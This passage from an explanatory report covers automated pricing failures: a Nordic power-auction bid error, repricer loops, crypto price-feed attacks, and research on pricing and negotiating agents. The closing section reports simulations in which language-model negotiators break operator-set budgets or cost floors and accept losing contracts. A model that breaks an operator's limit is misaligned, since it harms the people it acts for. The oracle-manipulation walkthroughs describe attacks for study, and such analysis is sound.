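The orders were still missing when the deadline passed at 13:05 CET. Under the standard procedure, the Nordic and Baltic countries decoupled, meaning they left the joint calculation and waited. In the other regions, the remaining exchanges reopened their order books at 13:10, gave members 15 minutes to change their bids, and ran the auction without the affected exchange. Nord Pool published prices for western and central Europe at 14:11. Once the affected exchange had fixed its problem in the Nordic region, members there had 20 minutes to amend their orders before a new gate closure at 16:20. Final prices for the region appeared at 17:45, four hours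 and 40 minutes after the missed deadline. Nord Pool acknowledged that this had disrupted the market, but the delay was about as long as the one Merikoski had been willing to accept in 2023.

So the joint auction could wait, reopen and run again in one part of Europe while the rest went ahead. The exchanges had agreed in advance on how to handle missing orders, and software can detect a missing file without judging its contents. But Kinect's order arrived on time and in the right format. Someone would have had to decide that it was wrong, and no rule made anyone responsible for removing it.

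### What the regulators decided

Within a month, in a December 2023 note, Finland asked the European Commission to revise the EU regulation on market coupling (CACM) so that exchanges would have the power and the duty to correct obviously erroneous offers. Finland warned that someone with hostile intentions could exploit the same weakness. It also wanted to lower the ceiling on auction prices to between €1,000 and €2,000, but that would not have affected Kinect's bid, which drove the price to the floor. A floor of −€100 would have cut the €28.2 million to about €5 million, if prices in the other 14 hours had stayed the same.

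The Norwegian regulator, NVE-RME, investigated the exchange on behalf of its Nordic counterparts and closed the inquiry on 8 October 2024. Its *Conclusion of inquiry following bid error in Finland* (2024) found, on the information available, that Nord Pool had not violated any obligation under CACM. That finding is consistent with Finland's complaint that the rules did not require exchanges to correct such an error. The regulator did not conclude that Nord Pool had handled the alarm well, and it asked the exchange to keep strengthening its safeguards. It said it would take the lessons into the discussions then under way on revising CACM, but it did not endorse the specific duty that Finland had proposed.

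In December 2025, Finland's energy regulator, Energiavirasto, concluded that Kinect had acted negligently, according to Mediafax's *Traderul care a provocat prăbușirea pieței de energie din Finlanda*. It found that the company had breached the ban on market manipulation in REMIT, the EU regulation on wholesale energy trading, because the order had given false or misleading signals about the supply of electricity. Nobody has shown a deliberate scheme, but a breach does not require intent. Norway's regulator makes the same point about its national rules in NVE's *Erroneous orders in the Day-Ahead market may constitute a breach*, and tells companies to have routines that make such errors less likely.

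Energiavirasto has since proposed a penalty of €9.25 million, which ERR's *Soome regulaator nõuab energiafirmalt turumanipulatsiooni eest trahvi* gives as 5.5% of Kinect Energy Sweden's 2023 turnover. The maximum is 10%. MTV Uutiset's *Suomen sähkömarkkinat sotkeneelle firmalle vaaditaan 9 miljoonan sakkoa* reports that this is the first time the regulator has sought a fine for a breach of REMIT, and that Finland's Market Court will decide. The penalty would add roughly a fifth to what the mistake has already cost Kinect. It would go to the Finnish state, not to the producers and retailers who lost money on the false price.

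## What happens when pricing agents take their inputs from each other's prices?

Kinect's bid was based on a wrong wind forecast, but a pricing agent can also reach an absurd price when all its inputs are correct. Many online shops set prices based on what rivals charge. If a rival's software does the same, each agent's output becomes the other's input.

### Two repricers and one book

Suppose shop A always charges *a* times shop B's price, and shop B always charges *b* times shop A's. In one round, each shop updates once, and both prices end up multiplied by *a* × *b*:

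price after *n* rounds = starting price × (*a* × *b*)ⁿ

Prices grow without limit if the product is above 1 and shrink towards zero if it is below 1. At exactly 1 they stay where they are, even if someone has mistyped the starting price.

| Shop A charges | Shop B charges | *a* × *b* | $100 after 52 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17% less than B | 27.0589% more than A | 1.2684 | about $23.4 million |
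| 5% less than B | 5% more than A | 0.9975 | $88 |
| 2% less than B | 2% less than A | 0.9604 | $12 |

The first row is a real case from April 2011, when two shops, profnath and bordeebook, were the only ones offering new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book, on Amazon. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the Berkeley biologist Michael Eisen describes how a colleague tried to buy a copy and found used ones from $35.54 and new ones from $1,730,045.91. Eisen kept reloading the page and found that once a day profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and a few hours later bordeebook set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Bordeebook's price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97.

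If the listings started near $100, they took about 52 rounds to reach that peak, so the two shops had let the loop run for about seven weeks.

Each rule made some sense by itself. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its only competitor. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, so it needed a markup. Neither rule used the shop's own costs or the price of the used copies, so nothing kept the prices from rising.

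An error can shrink over time if the pricing rule gives some weight to a sensible fixed price. Suppose both shops charge the average of $100 and the rival's price, and an error puts shop A at $200. Shop B moves to $150, then A comes down to $125, B to $112.50 and A to $106.25. Each round of changes by both shops removes three quarters of the remaining error, and the prices settle at $100.

### Why a falling price costs more than a rising one

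Used copies were available for $35.54, so nobody had a reason to pay millions for a new one. An overpriced listing only loses its seller some sales, but an underpriced one sells quickly, through the same adverse selection that ruined the freight broker's quotes.

If two shops sell a kettle for $30 that costs them $20, and each undercuts the other by 2% every round, both are selling below cost after 11 rounds. A shop with 50 kettles in stock can lose nearly $1,000 if the price keeps falling. At one round a day, someone will probably notice in time, but at one round a minute, the price falls below cost within 11 minutes.

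Sellers on Amazon's British site lost money on Friday 12 December 2014, when RepricerExpress, a tool that adjusts sellers' prices to match the competition, listed some of their goods for as little as one penny between 7pm and 8pm. ABC7 quotes a seller who saw people "buying 10, 50, 100 copies of everything". One buyer took 95 board games that normally cost £12.99.

RepricerExpress stopped the fault within about an hour, but some wrong prices remained. Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014) reproduces the company's emails to customers. At 23:08 the company was still replacing wrong prices with the ones sellers had originally uploaded, and it finished most of that work early on Saturday. One seller said his entire stock had gone in under two hours.

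Amazon said it had immediately cancelled the vast majority of the orders at no cost to the sellers, but some had already shipped. The games retailer Go2Games had shipped goods worth £10,990.78 for which customers paid £146.59. A fancy-dress company put its loss at over $30,000, according to Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014). The Independent's *Amazon 1p glitch* estimated that the fault could cost retailers hundreds of thousands of pounds in total. Most of these figures come from sellers in the first few days, before they knew which orders Amazon would cancel.

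Fortune also called the fault a "self-reinforcing loop" but named no source. RepricerExpress told its customers that it was "an issue with our software", and Channel 4 News reported three days later that the cause was still unclear. A software fault fits the facts better than a loop. A loop needs a rival that responds to price changes on each item, yet the prices of games, costumes and other unrelated goods collapsed within the same hour. The board game would have needed 1,298 successive one-penny cuts to fall from £12.99 to a penny.

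### When other software obeys a thinly traded price

Bordeebook's $23.7 million listing was harmless partly because no other business relied on it. Crypto lending platforms rely on outside prices for every loan. A borrower deposits one token as collateral, and the platform's software lends out another, up to a set share of the collateral's value. If that value falls too far, anyone may repay part of the debt in exchange for collateral (liquidation). No employee reviews the loan or the liquidation. The software gets its prices from a feed, or oracle, which copies them from elsewhere onto the blockchain.

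If the price feed is too high, borrowers take out more than their collateral is worth, and if it is too low, outsiders can take good collateral for almost nothing.

On 22 February 2026, an attacker drained a lending pool run by YieldBlox on the Stellar blockchain by inflating the price of USTRY, a token the pool accepted that was worth about $1.06. Halborn's *Explained* reports that the only market maker, a trader who stands ready to buy and sell, had withdrawn from the USTRY market, and that nobody had traded there for 15 minutes. The price feed published a volume-weighted average, which is the total money paid divided by the number of tokens traded. If people had just traded 100,000 tokens at $1.06, one more token at $107 would have raised the average by about a tenth of a cent. Because there were no other trades in the window, the average equaled the price the attacker paid.

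The attacker pushed the price of USTRY to about $107, and the feed copied it. In one of the loans listed in BlockSec's *YieldBlox DAO Incident on Stellar* (2026), the attacker borrowed about 1 million USDC, a token pegged to the dollar, against 12,881 USTRY. That collateral was worth about $13,700, but the pool valued it at about $1.38 million. Halborn puts the total loss at $10.2 million. A freeze on the attacker's addresses later locked $7.5 million of it, according to Protos' *YieldBlox lending pool hit by $10M hack on Stellar*.

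Reflector, which runs the feed, insisted that it had "quoted correct prices". That is true in a narrow sense, since the feed accurately reported a trade, as profnath's software accurately read bordeebook's listing. BlockSec blames YieldBlox for valuing collateral by a market that one person could move so easily. BlockSec's reading seems fairer, because a single trade in an empty market is poor evidence of what thousands of tokens would fetch.

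Such an attack is profitable if the loans exceed the cost of moving the price. Another lending platform, Moonwell, lost almost $9 million this way in August 2026. According to Protos' *Moonwell's latest $9M attack marks four incidents in a year*, the attacker spent $7 million pushing up the price of a token called MAMO and lost an estimated $3.8 million reselling it. That leaves a profit of about $5 million.

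Adding a second price source does not necessarily correct a false price. In September 2026, the lender Nostra's feed blended a manipulated quote for the token NSTR with an unmanipulated one, and the result was about 8,306 times too high. Rekt's *Nostra* (2026) cites an estimate that the attacker borrowed roughly $3.5 million against tokens worth $421. If the feed weighted the two quotes equally, the manipulated one must have been more than 16,000 times too high.

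Moonwell had already lost money in February 2026 without anyone manipulating a market. On 15 February, a change to its price feeds took effect after a vote. One of the tokens affected was cbETH, a form of the cryptocurrency ether issued by the exchange Coinbase. The software should have multiplied cbETH's price in ether, about 1.12, by the dollar price of ether to get roughly $2,200. It skipped the multiplication and valued each cbETH at $1.12. This was a unit error, like the freight broker's confusion of miles and kilometres, but it made the price almost 2,000 times too low.

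Bots began liquidating loans at once. They could repay about a dollar of debt and take a token worth $2,200, and they took 1,096 tokens, worth about $2.4 million in total. According to Rekt's *Moonwell*, the firm Anthias Labs spotted the error after four minutes. Moonwell then cut its borrowing limits, but CoinDesk's *Moonwell's $1.12 nightmare* (2026) reports that correcting the feed required another vote and a five-day delay, so this safeguard against hasty changes kept the wrong price in place.

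Moonwell was left with $1.78 million of debt with no collateral behind it. According to MEXC's *Moonwell Proposes $2.68M Recovery Plan After cbETH Liquidation Incident Harms 181 Borrowers* (2026), 181 borrowers lost about $2.68 million net. Moonwell proposed to repay them over 12 months, mostly from future income. The two figures may overlap, so adding them could overstate the damage.

An AI tool had helped write the faulty change, and people had approved it. A security auditor at first blamed the tool, but later said that even senior developers could have made the mistake and criticised Moonwell's testing instead, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*. A test that compared the new price with the previous day's would have caught the mistake.

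Three months earlier, Moonwell had suffered the opposite error. A feed valued one wrsETH, another token tied to ether, at about 1.65 million ether, or $5.8 billion. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction* reports that an attacker began borrowing against the token within 30 seconds. Exchanges are also exposed to bad feeds, and a failed one at the crypto exchange Quoine led to a court case over whether the resulting trades were binding.

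### Language-model agents in simulated markets

The shops and lending platforms ran fixed rules in real markets, whereas the 2025 and 2026 research on price loops among language-model agents comes from simulations. Nobody seems to have documented such a loop in a real market. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of language-model agents in finance, describes how one could form when trend-following agents buy because a price is rising and push it higher. Agents that expect the price to return to normal sell instead and pull it back, so stability depends on the balance between the two groups.

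Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, built a market in which the agents' own forecasts make the price. Six agents predict the next price of an asset for 50 periods, and the current price is:

price = (average forecast of the next price + 3) ÷ 1.05

The asset is worth 60, and if everyone predicts 60, the price is 60. If everyone predicts 100, the price is about 98, so an error of 40 in the forecasts becomes an error of about 38 in the price. If the agents used the last price they saw as their forecast, the error would fade, as it does between two repricers whose multipliers have a product below 1. A bubble can form only if agents respond to a price rise by predicting a further one.

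Some of the 15 models tested did this and drove the price above 300, five times the asset's value of 60. Others kept the price near 60. When Saxena and colleagues mixed models in one market, identical set-ups sometimes stayed calm and sometimes produced repeated bubbles, without any outside shock. Advanced models that had kept to the true value on their own began following trends when placed among trend-followers. That could earn them more money but also make the price swing more.

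Having more agents can also make a crash more likely. In simulations for *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a large sale of shares lowered the price by 2.6% when no language-model agents were present. With 200 agents that ran on a DeepSeek model and sold as their losses grew, the same sale led to a flash crash in 32% of runs, and with 300 agents it did so in 94%. Agents that ran on a model called Luna did not trade on price changes alone and caused no additional crashes.

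*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulates a situation closer to that of the two repricers. Five firms sell the same product for up to 365 days. The product costs them $1 a unit, and each customer compares three firms and buys from the cheapest. There were only three runs per set-up, or 15 firms. When all five firms ran on Gemini 3 Flash, 13 of the 15 (87%) went bankrupt. With GPT 5.4, 10 did (67%), and with Claude Sonnet 4.6, none did.

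Karten and colleagues blame firms that undercut each other until they sell below cost, but their set-up probably exaggerates the danger. Each firm starts with $500 and each day pays $2 in overheads and a 5% tax on its cash. At that rate, a firm that stays out of the price war and sells nothing is bankrupt after 51 days. This may help explain why, when each customer could compare all five firms, more than 65% went bankrupt with every model, even though all five had instructions never to sell below cost.

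Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that prices can also stay high. They simulated sellers of identical goods, where all buyers choose the cheapest seller. Agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every period could keep prices well above cost. When agents instead saw only a summary of past results and chose a mix of prices for the next 25 periods, prices drifted down towards cost. When the researchers paired agents with different set-ups, one sometimes held a high price while the other repeatedly undercut it, and both prices stayed above cost.

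High prices increase the sellers' profits at their customers' expense. But an operator cannot tell from its own model and instructions whether prices will rise or fall, because that also depends on what data the agent sees, how often it reprices and how the rival's agent responds. A test against a rival with fixed prices would not show that response.

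## Can buyers or rivals mislead a pricing algorithm on purpose, and what does it cost?

A buyer can mislead a pricing agent that learns from its own sales just by turning down a good offer, because the agent treats each refusal as a sign that its price was too high. The attacker who drained YieldBlox's lending pool, by contrast, had to pay about a hundred times a token's value to create a false price. Research on deceiving agents through refusals consists mostly of mathematical proofs about statistical pricing agents that work without human review, so the dollar amounts below come from worked examples rather than real companies.

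### Learning a price from sales alone

Suppose a web publisher sells one advertising slot each time a reader opens a page. Its pricing agent asks between $0 and $1 for each slot, and a single advertiser accepts or refuses. The advertiser would pay up to $0.80 for any slot, but the agent sees only whether each slot sold. Researchers call this posted pricing. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) explains that it fits online advertising because, although ad exchanges sell slots by auction, the publisher's minimum price determines what a bidder pays when no one else bids.

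The usual measure of such an agent is its regret, the revenue it loses compared with charging the best fixed price from the start. Here that price is $0.80, so over *T* slots:

regret = *T* × $0.80 − revenue

Selling a slot for $0.70 adds $0.10 to the regret. Asking $0.81 adds the full $0.80, because the slot goes unsold.

The agent can search for the right price by halving. It offers a slot at the middle of the range of possible prices, discards the lower half if the slot sells and the upper half if it doesn't, and repeats. If the advertiser responds truthfully, the agent sells at $0.50 and $0.75, fails to sell at $0.875 and $0.8125, and after 14 slots has narrowed the advertiser's limit to within a hundredth of a cent. If it then charges the bottom of the remaining range, its regret over 10,000 slots is about $5.30, out of a possible revenue of $8,000.

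Now suppose the first answer is false, and the agent records a refusal at $0.50. It rules out every higher price, then asks $0.25, $0.375 and $0.4375. Slots sell at all of these prices, and the price keeps rising towards $0.50 but never passes it. The agent loses at least $0.30 on every slot, or $3,000 over 10,000 slots. The agent can't detect the error from later sales, because an advertiser with a true limit just under $0.50 would have given the same answers.

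A rival publisher would gain by misleading the agent into pricing too high. Suppose the advertiser's limit is only $0.40, and the rival poses as a customer, buys the first slot at $0.50 and later cancels. The agent discards every price below $0.50 and never sells to the real advertiser, which costs it all of the $4,000 it could have earned. The publisher using the agent would probably notice that sales had stopped, whereas an agent that sells every slot at just under $0.50 looks successful.

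### What it costs to recheck

The agent can protect itself by testing prices it has already ruled out. *Toward Optimal Regret in Robust Pricing* (Kalupahana, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) has the agent test both ends of the remaining price range each time before halving it. The bottom price should sell and the top price should not. If either result contradicts this, the agent goes back one step.

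After the false refusal at $0.50, the remaining range is $0 to $0.50. The agent offers a slot at $0.50 again, the advertiser buys, and the agent returns to the full range. Because of the false answer, the agent has sold two extra slots at $0.50, at a total cost of about $0.60. But rechecking also costs money when every answer is true, because the advertiser will refuse each offer that tests the top price.

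The answers to the rechecks can be false too, so the agent needs a rule for when to stop. Kalupahana and colleagues use a corruption budget, *C*, which is the maximum number of rounds with false feedback. If the agent knows *C*, it narrows the range to 1/*T* and then tests both ends until they have passed *C* + 1 times. A wrong range can pass a test only if at least one answer is false. That can happen at most *C* times, so a range that has passed *C* + 1 tests must be right, and the agent charges its bottom price from then on. Kalupahana and colleagues prove that the regret is at most:

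5 × log₂ *T* + 19 × *C* + 3

For 10,000 slots and one false answer, the limit is about $88, compared with at least $3,000 for plain halving. Doubling the number of slots raises the limit by only $5, and each additional false answer raises it by $19.

An agent that doesn't randomise its prices can't avoid some cost per false answer. Suppose the advertiser's limit is either $0.33 or $0.67, and false answers make the two cases look identical for the first *C* slots. A price above $0.33 loses the sale if the limit is low, and a price of $0.33 or less gives away at least $0.34 if the limit is high. The agent's regret therefore grows in proportion to *C* in at least one of the two cases, whatever prices it sets.

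If *C* is unknown, no number of tests is certain to be enough, so the agent keeps testing the top price at random, but less and less often as the range passes more tests. The proven limit on regret is then much higher. For 10,000 slots, one false answer and a 1% chance that the guarantee fails, the limit is about $4,770, which is more than plain halving loses in the example. The guarantee becomes useful only over longer periods. Over a million slots, the limit is about $8,200, while plain halving loses $300,000 from one false answer.

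These are worst-case limits, and the agent will often do better. If every answer is true, it will test the top price about 300 times in 10,000 slots on average, which costs the publisher roughly $240 in lost sales, or 3% of its possible revenue. These tests protect against false answers, which may never come.

### When every offer is different

Real ad slots differ in page, size and time of day, and truckloads differ in distance, weight and date. An agent that prices such goods has to learn how much each feature adds to what a buyer will pay. *Contextual Search in the Presence of Irrational Agents* (Krishnamurthy, Lykouris and colleagues, 2020) gave the first guarantee for this problem when some of the buyers' answers are arbitrarily false. It assumes that the most a buyer will pay is a weighted sum of *d* features, with weights the agent doesn't know.

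Ordinary algorithms for this problem discard every set of weights that contradicts an answer, so one false answer can permanently eliminate the true weights. Krishnamurthy and colleagues collect a batch of answers first and discard a set of weights only if it contradicts more than *C* of them, where *C* is the number of false answers to be tolerated. With *d* features, they need 2*dC*(*d* + 1) + 1 answers per batch, which is 25 for three features and one false answer, but 1,101 for ten features and five false answers.

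*Robust Contextual Pricing* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler method with a better guarantee. The agent runs *C* + 1 copies of an ordinary pricing algorithm and charges the highest price any copy suggests. Each answer goes to only one copy, so at least one copy never receives a false answer. If the slot sells, the agent earns at least as much as a copy with no false answers would have earned alone. If it doesn't sell, the agent uses the refusal to update the copy that suggested the price, and drops any copy that collects too many refusals.

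This method's weakness is that the publisher loses revenue while each copy learns, so the number of false answers multiplies a loss that grows with *T*. Two papers from 2026 separate the loss caused by false answers from the loss that grows with *T*. Kalupahana and colleagues do this for identical goods, and *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (Castiglioni and Stradi, 2026) does it for goods that differ. The table shows how regret grows in each case, leaving out constants and the allowed chance of failure.

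| Work | Goods | Regret if *C* is known | Regret if *C* is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Different | *C* · *d*³ · (log *T*)² | (*C* + log *T*) · *d*³ · (log *T*)² |
| Gupta and colleagues | Different | *C* · *d* · log log *T* | (*C* + log *T*) · *d* · log log *T* |
| Kalupahana and colleagues | Identical | *C* + log *T* | *C* + (log *T*)² |
| Castiglioni and Stradi | Different | *C* · *d* + *d*² · log *T* | *C* · *d* + *d*² · log *T* + *d* · (log *T*)² |

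Adding the costs, as in *C* + log *T*, gives a lower total than multiplying them, as in *C* log log *T*, only if the number of false answers, *C*, is large. For a million identical slots, log *T* is about 20 and log log *T* about 4.3. With 100 false answers, the first formula gives 120 and the second 430. With two false answers, they give 22 and 8.6. Ideally, the total would be *C* + log log *T*, but Gupta and colleagues prove that no algorithm without randomness can achieve that, even if it is given *C*.

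The newest algorithm is also far from practical. Castiglioni and Stradi estimate that its computing time per price can grow as fast as *T* to the power *d*, where *T* is the number of slots and *d* is the number of features. With 10,000 slots and three features, that is about a trillion steps for each price.

Castiglioni and Stradi also show that not knowing *C* adds regret that no algorithm can avoid. Even when the goods are identical, no agent without this knowledge can guarantee, with probability at least 1 − 1/*T*, that its regret stays within a multiple of *C* plus a term that grows more slowly than (log *T*)².

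Their proof compares two advertisers. One has a limit of $0.50 and always answers truthfully, while the other has a limit of $1 and some of its answers are false. Both buy at $0.50 or less, so the agent can tell them apart only by testing a higher price, and every such test loses a sale if the limit really is $0.50. An agent that tests too rarely will have long stretches with only a few tests. An attacker who falsifies randomly chosen rounds in such a stretch has a good enough chance of falsifying the answer to every test. If that happens, the agent keeps charging half of what the advertiser would pay.

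### When it pays to refuse a good offer

The guarantees for an unknown *C* assume that whoever falsifies the answers picks the rounds before seeing the agent's price. That assumption is reasonable for a faulty database, but an advertiser sees the price before it answers and can refuse only during the tests. In the 10,000-slot example, about 320 refusals of offers at $0.50 would hold the price just below that level for all the other slots and save the advertiser about $2,900.

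Ordinary regret can fail to capture such a loss. If the advertiser refuses every price above $0.10, the best fixed price given those answers is $0.10. An agent that learns to charge $0.10 has almost no regret, although it gives up $0.70 on every slot. Amin and colleagues therefore measure strategic regret, which compares the agent's revenue with what it would have earned from an advertiser who answered truthfully.

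A lie pays off almost at once against plain halving. If the advertiser refuses $0.50, it gives up a gain of $0.30, but the next price is $0.25, which gives it a gain of $0.55. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014), in *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, point out that a single lie can push the price below half of the buyer's limit. In this example, refusing is worthwhile if the advertiser values a gain on the next slot at more than about 40% of the same gain now.

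Whether a pricing agent can resist manipulation depends on how much buyers care about later purchases. Amin and colleagues prove that if buyers value future gains as much as present ones, every pricing algorithm loses an amount proportional to the number of slots. They argue that advertisers are usually impatient, since an advertisement for a film is almost worthless long after the film's release. Spot buyers are often in a hurry too, but a shipper who needs a truck tomorrow may need another every day for a year, and so has good reason to care about next month's prices.

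One defence is to lower the price slowly. Amin and colleagues' agent starts at $1, cuts the price by about 1% after each refusal and keeps it the same after each sale. A truthful advertiser refuses 23 times and then buys at about $0.795, giving a total regret of about $64. A strategic advertiser that values each slot 10% less than the one before does best to refuse eight or nine more offers and then buy at about $0.73, which raises the regret to roughly $700. Plain halving would lose over $3,000 to the same strategic advertiser, but only $5.30 to a truthful one.

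Mohri and Muñoz Medina instead make the advertiser wait. After a refusal, the agent repeats the same price for *r* rounds before lowering it. They prove that the advertiser will refuse a price below its limit only if:

limit − price < γʳ ÷ ((1 − γ)(1 − γʳ)) × (drop + γ × rise)

Here γ is the value of a gain on the next slot relative to the same gain now, drop is the largest price cut a refusal could bring, and rise is the price increase after a sale. For the first price of $0.50, the drop is at most $0.50 and the rise is $0.25. If γ is 0.9, repeating the price 31 times is enough to make the refusal unprofitable.

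The same rule also harms truthful advertisers. An advertiser that refuses $0.875 because that price is too high is offered it for 31 rounds, and the publisher loses $24.80 in sales. Mohri and Muñoz Medina therefore combine the rule with a search that produces fewer refusals than halving does. As γ approaches 1, the required number of repeats grows without limit, which agrees with the finding that fully patient buyers can't be deterred.

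These defences can matter less when more buyers compete. When two advertisers want the same slot, the exchange charges the winner at least the second-highest bid, so an advertiser who refuses to pay more than $0.10 loses the slot to the other bidder. A seller may still learn from what several buyers say they would pay, and *Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing* (Huh and Kandasamy, 2026) studies buyers who misreport those amounts to influence later prices.

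Sellers also have an incentive to mislead an agent that is buying. Transporeon's engine adjusts its offers to truckers as they respond, so a carrier that drives the same lane every week has a reason to turn down acceptable rates at first. Whether this works depends on how many other carriers want the load.

### What the proofs leave out

Regret measures forgone revenue, and an advertising slot costs the publisher almost nothing to supply. Suppose instead that each sale costs the seller $0.60. After one false refusal at $0.50, plain halving sells 10,000 units at just under $0.50 each. The regret is still about $3,000, but $1,000 of it is a loss and $2,000 is forgone profit. An agent that rechecks its prices can also sell below cost, because the guarantees don't rule out test prices under $0.60.

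The guarantees also become useless if too many answers are false. With 10,000 slots and a known *C*, the limit on regret exceeds the publisher's maximum possible revenue of $8,000 once more than 417 answers, about 4%, are false. A software fault that records every sale as a refusal for one day could easily produce more false answers than that, as could a patient buyer that refuses every offer above $0.50. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call strategic refusals "a structured version of corruption", but their model assumes buyers don't think ahead.

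Kalupahana and colleagues assume the buyer's limit never changes, which is a more serious problem for spot markets. Once their agent has confirmed a price with a known *C*, it stops testing. If the limit then fell from $0.80 to $0.70, the agent would keep asking almost $0.80 and sell nothing more. An agent that reacts quickly to real price changes has to rely on recent refusals, which makes it easier to mislead.

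Buyers in these models can only accept or refuse, whereas a company that negotiates with a language model can also try to talk it into a better price. In most of these models, the buyer also knows exactly how the algorithm works. Real buyers would have to work that out by trial and error, and could miss a purchase they wanted each time they refused unnecessarily.

There is little evidence from real markets. Amin and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Edelman and Ostrovsky, which found that advertisers bid strategically in auctions for search advertisements and that this reduced the seller's revenue. The study shows that companies will try to manipulate an automated market where they buy repeatedly. But those advertisers were bidding against one another, so the study doesn't measure how much a learning agent would lose to a single buyer who keeps refusing its prices.

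## Do language-model negotiators keep to their operators' limits?

Unlike the advertiser in the online auctions, a carrier that negotiates with a language model can argue, plead, mention other offers or claim that someone has already settled the price. The model's limit is often just a sentence in its instructions, such as "never pay more than $800 for this truck". The model has to apply that limit to every offer and keep it secret from the carrier, but nothing in the model prevents it from bidding $850.

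Most of the evidence on whether language models keep to their operators' limits comes from simulations in which two models bargain and no person reviews the result. Some older or smaller models broke their limits in more than a third of negotiations, while the best recent ones did so in fewer than one in a hundred. An agent can also make a bad deal while staying within its limit.

### A limit stated as a number

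Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had language models bargain over cars, homes and electronic devices. They collected 100 real products with their retail prices and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to estimate what each had cost the seller. Both agents received the retail price, but only the seller's agent received the cost estimate. The seller's agent had instructions never to sell below that cost, and the buyer's agent had instructions never to exceed a budget. Nine models played both roles against one another and against copies of themselves, over 50 of the products, with five budgets for each. This produced about 20,000 negotiations of up to 30 rounds.

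For a product that retails for $1,000 and cost the seller $700, the five budgets would be $1,200, $1,000, $850, $700 and $560. With the $560 budget, the right outcome is no deal, because every price is above the buyer's budget, below the seller's cost, or both.

Weaker models broke their operators' limits more often than stronger ones. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, bought over budget in 11.8% of cases and sold below cost in 7.9%. When the buyer's budget was lowest, it sold below cost in almost 18.5% of cases. GPT-3.5, already an old model at the time, did each in about 6% of cases. The strongest OpenAI models in the test (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) bought over budget in 2% to 3% of cases and sold below cost in less than 1%.

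These averages understate the risk for a buyer on a tight budget. No model overspent when its budget matched or exceeded the retail price, so every violation came from the three budgets below that price. If the rates count all negotiations, o3's overall rate of 2.7% works out to about 4.6% at those three budgets.

### A limit the agent has to work out

Liang and Xu set a harder task. One agent supplies goods that cost it $30 each, and the other buys them to resell at $60 each. They negotiate a quantity and a total payment over at most ten rounds. The buyer's agent knows whether average demand will be 80 or 40 units, while the supplier's agent considers both equally likely. If they fail to agree, both earn nothing. Each has instructions to reject any contract on which it expects to lose money.

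The supplier can check a contract with one multiplication, since 40 units cost it $1,200. The buyer has to estimate its sales:

buyer's expected profit = $60 × expected sales − payment

If demand averages 40 units and the buyer orders 40, it will sell fewer than 40 on average, because it has goods left over when demand is low and runs out when demand is high. If demand follows a bell-shaped distribution with the standard deviation of 10 that Liang and Xu used, expected sales are about 36 units, worth $2,160 at $60 each. An agent that multiplies 40 by $60 calculates revenue of $2,400, so it would accept a bill of $2,300 and lose $140 on average.

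Nine models each bargained with a copy of themselves, for a total of 2,160 negotiations. They reached agreement in 98.9% of them and captured 95.4% of the achievable surplus, the highest total profit the two firms could make together. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in theory, where a buyer who moves first makes an acceptable offer at once and a supplier who moves first needs a second round half the time. The extra rounds matter little if each takes seconds, but they could cause delays if a person has to approve every offer.

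A profitable deal always existed in this set-up, so the high agreement rate doesn't show that the agents could recognise a bad one. In 6.5% of the deals, at least one side accepted a contract worse than no deal. The three flagship models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max) never did so when they bargained with copies of themselves. The mid-range models did so in 0.6% of cases, and the three oldest models in 19.2%.

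Even the oldest models varied widely in how often they accepted losing contracts. GPT-4o-mini did so in 36.2% of cases, Qwen2.5-14B in 20.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 2.9%. Of the three, only Gemini 2.5 Flash is a reasoning model, meaning one that works through intermediate steps before it answers. In 109 of the 138 losing contracts, the buyer had agreed to pay more than its expected revenue.

GPT-4o-mini did far better in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, where its over-budget rate of 0.4% was the lowest of all nine models. This was partly because it closed few deals, and probably also because its budget was a number it could compare directly with the price. Liang and Xu can't tell whether their agents calculated wrongly or ignored the rule, and they treat both as the same failure because the operator gets the same losing contract. They cite a 2026 experiment by Chen and Huang in which language-model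 suppliers needed an explicit profit floor to bargain stably. It therefore seems safer for an operator to calculate the limit itself and give the agent the result.

The flagship models had no failures in 720 negotiations, but their true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. When Liang and Xu paired flagship models from different companies, three of the 1,440 deals were losing contracts. Qwen3-Max was the supplier in all three, which make up 0.6% of its 480 sales. Three cases are too few to show that an unfamiliar opponent makes a model more likely to agree to a losing contract, but they do show that the rate isn't zero. At 0.6%, a firm that made 1,100 contracts a day would have about seven losing ones daily.

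Liang and Xu also had to repair four contracts in which GPT-4o-mini had entered the price per unit instead of the total payment. They multiplied the price by the quantity. A live system without that repair would have sold each order for the price of one unit.

### Newer models with several buyers at once

*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models as sellers. The seller has one product and three possible buyers, whose budgets it doesn't know. It can send up to three messages to each buyer but only seven in total, so it can't send all three to every buyer. Liu and colleagues ran 256 negotiations per model, then repeated the test in a second market with five buyers, nine messages and less predictable budgets. The table shows how often sellers offered or accepted a price below cost, though some of those offers never became sales.

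| Model | Three buyers, without reasoning | Three buyers, with reasoning | Five buyers, without reasoning | Five buyers, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
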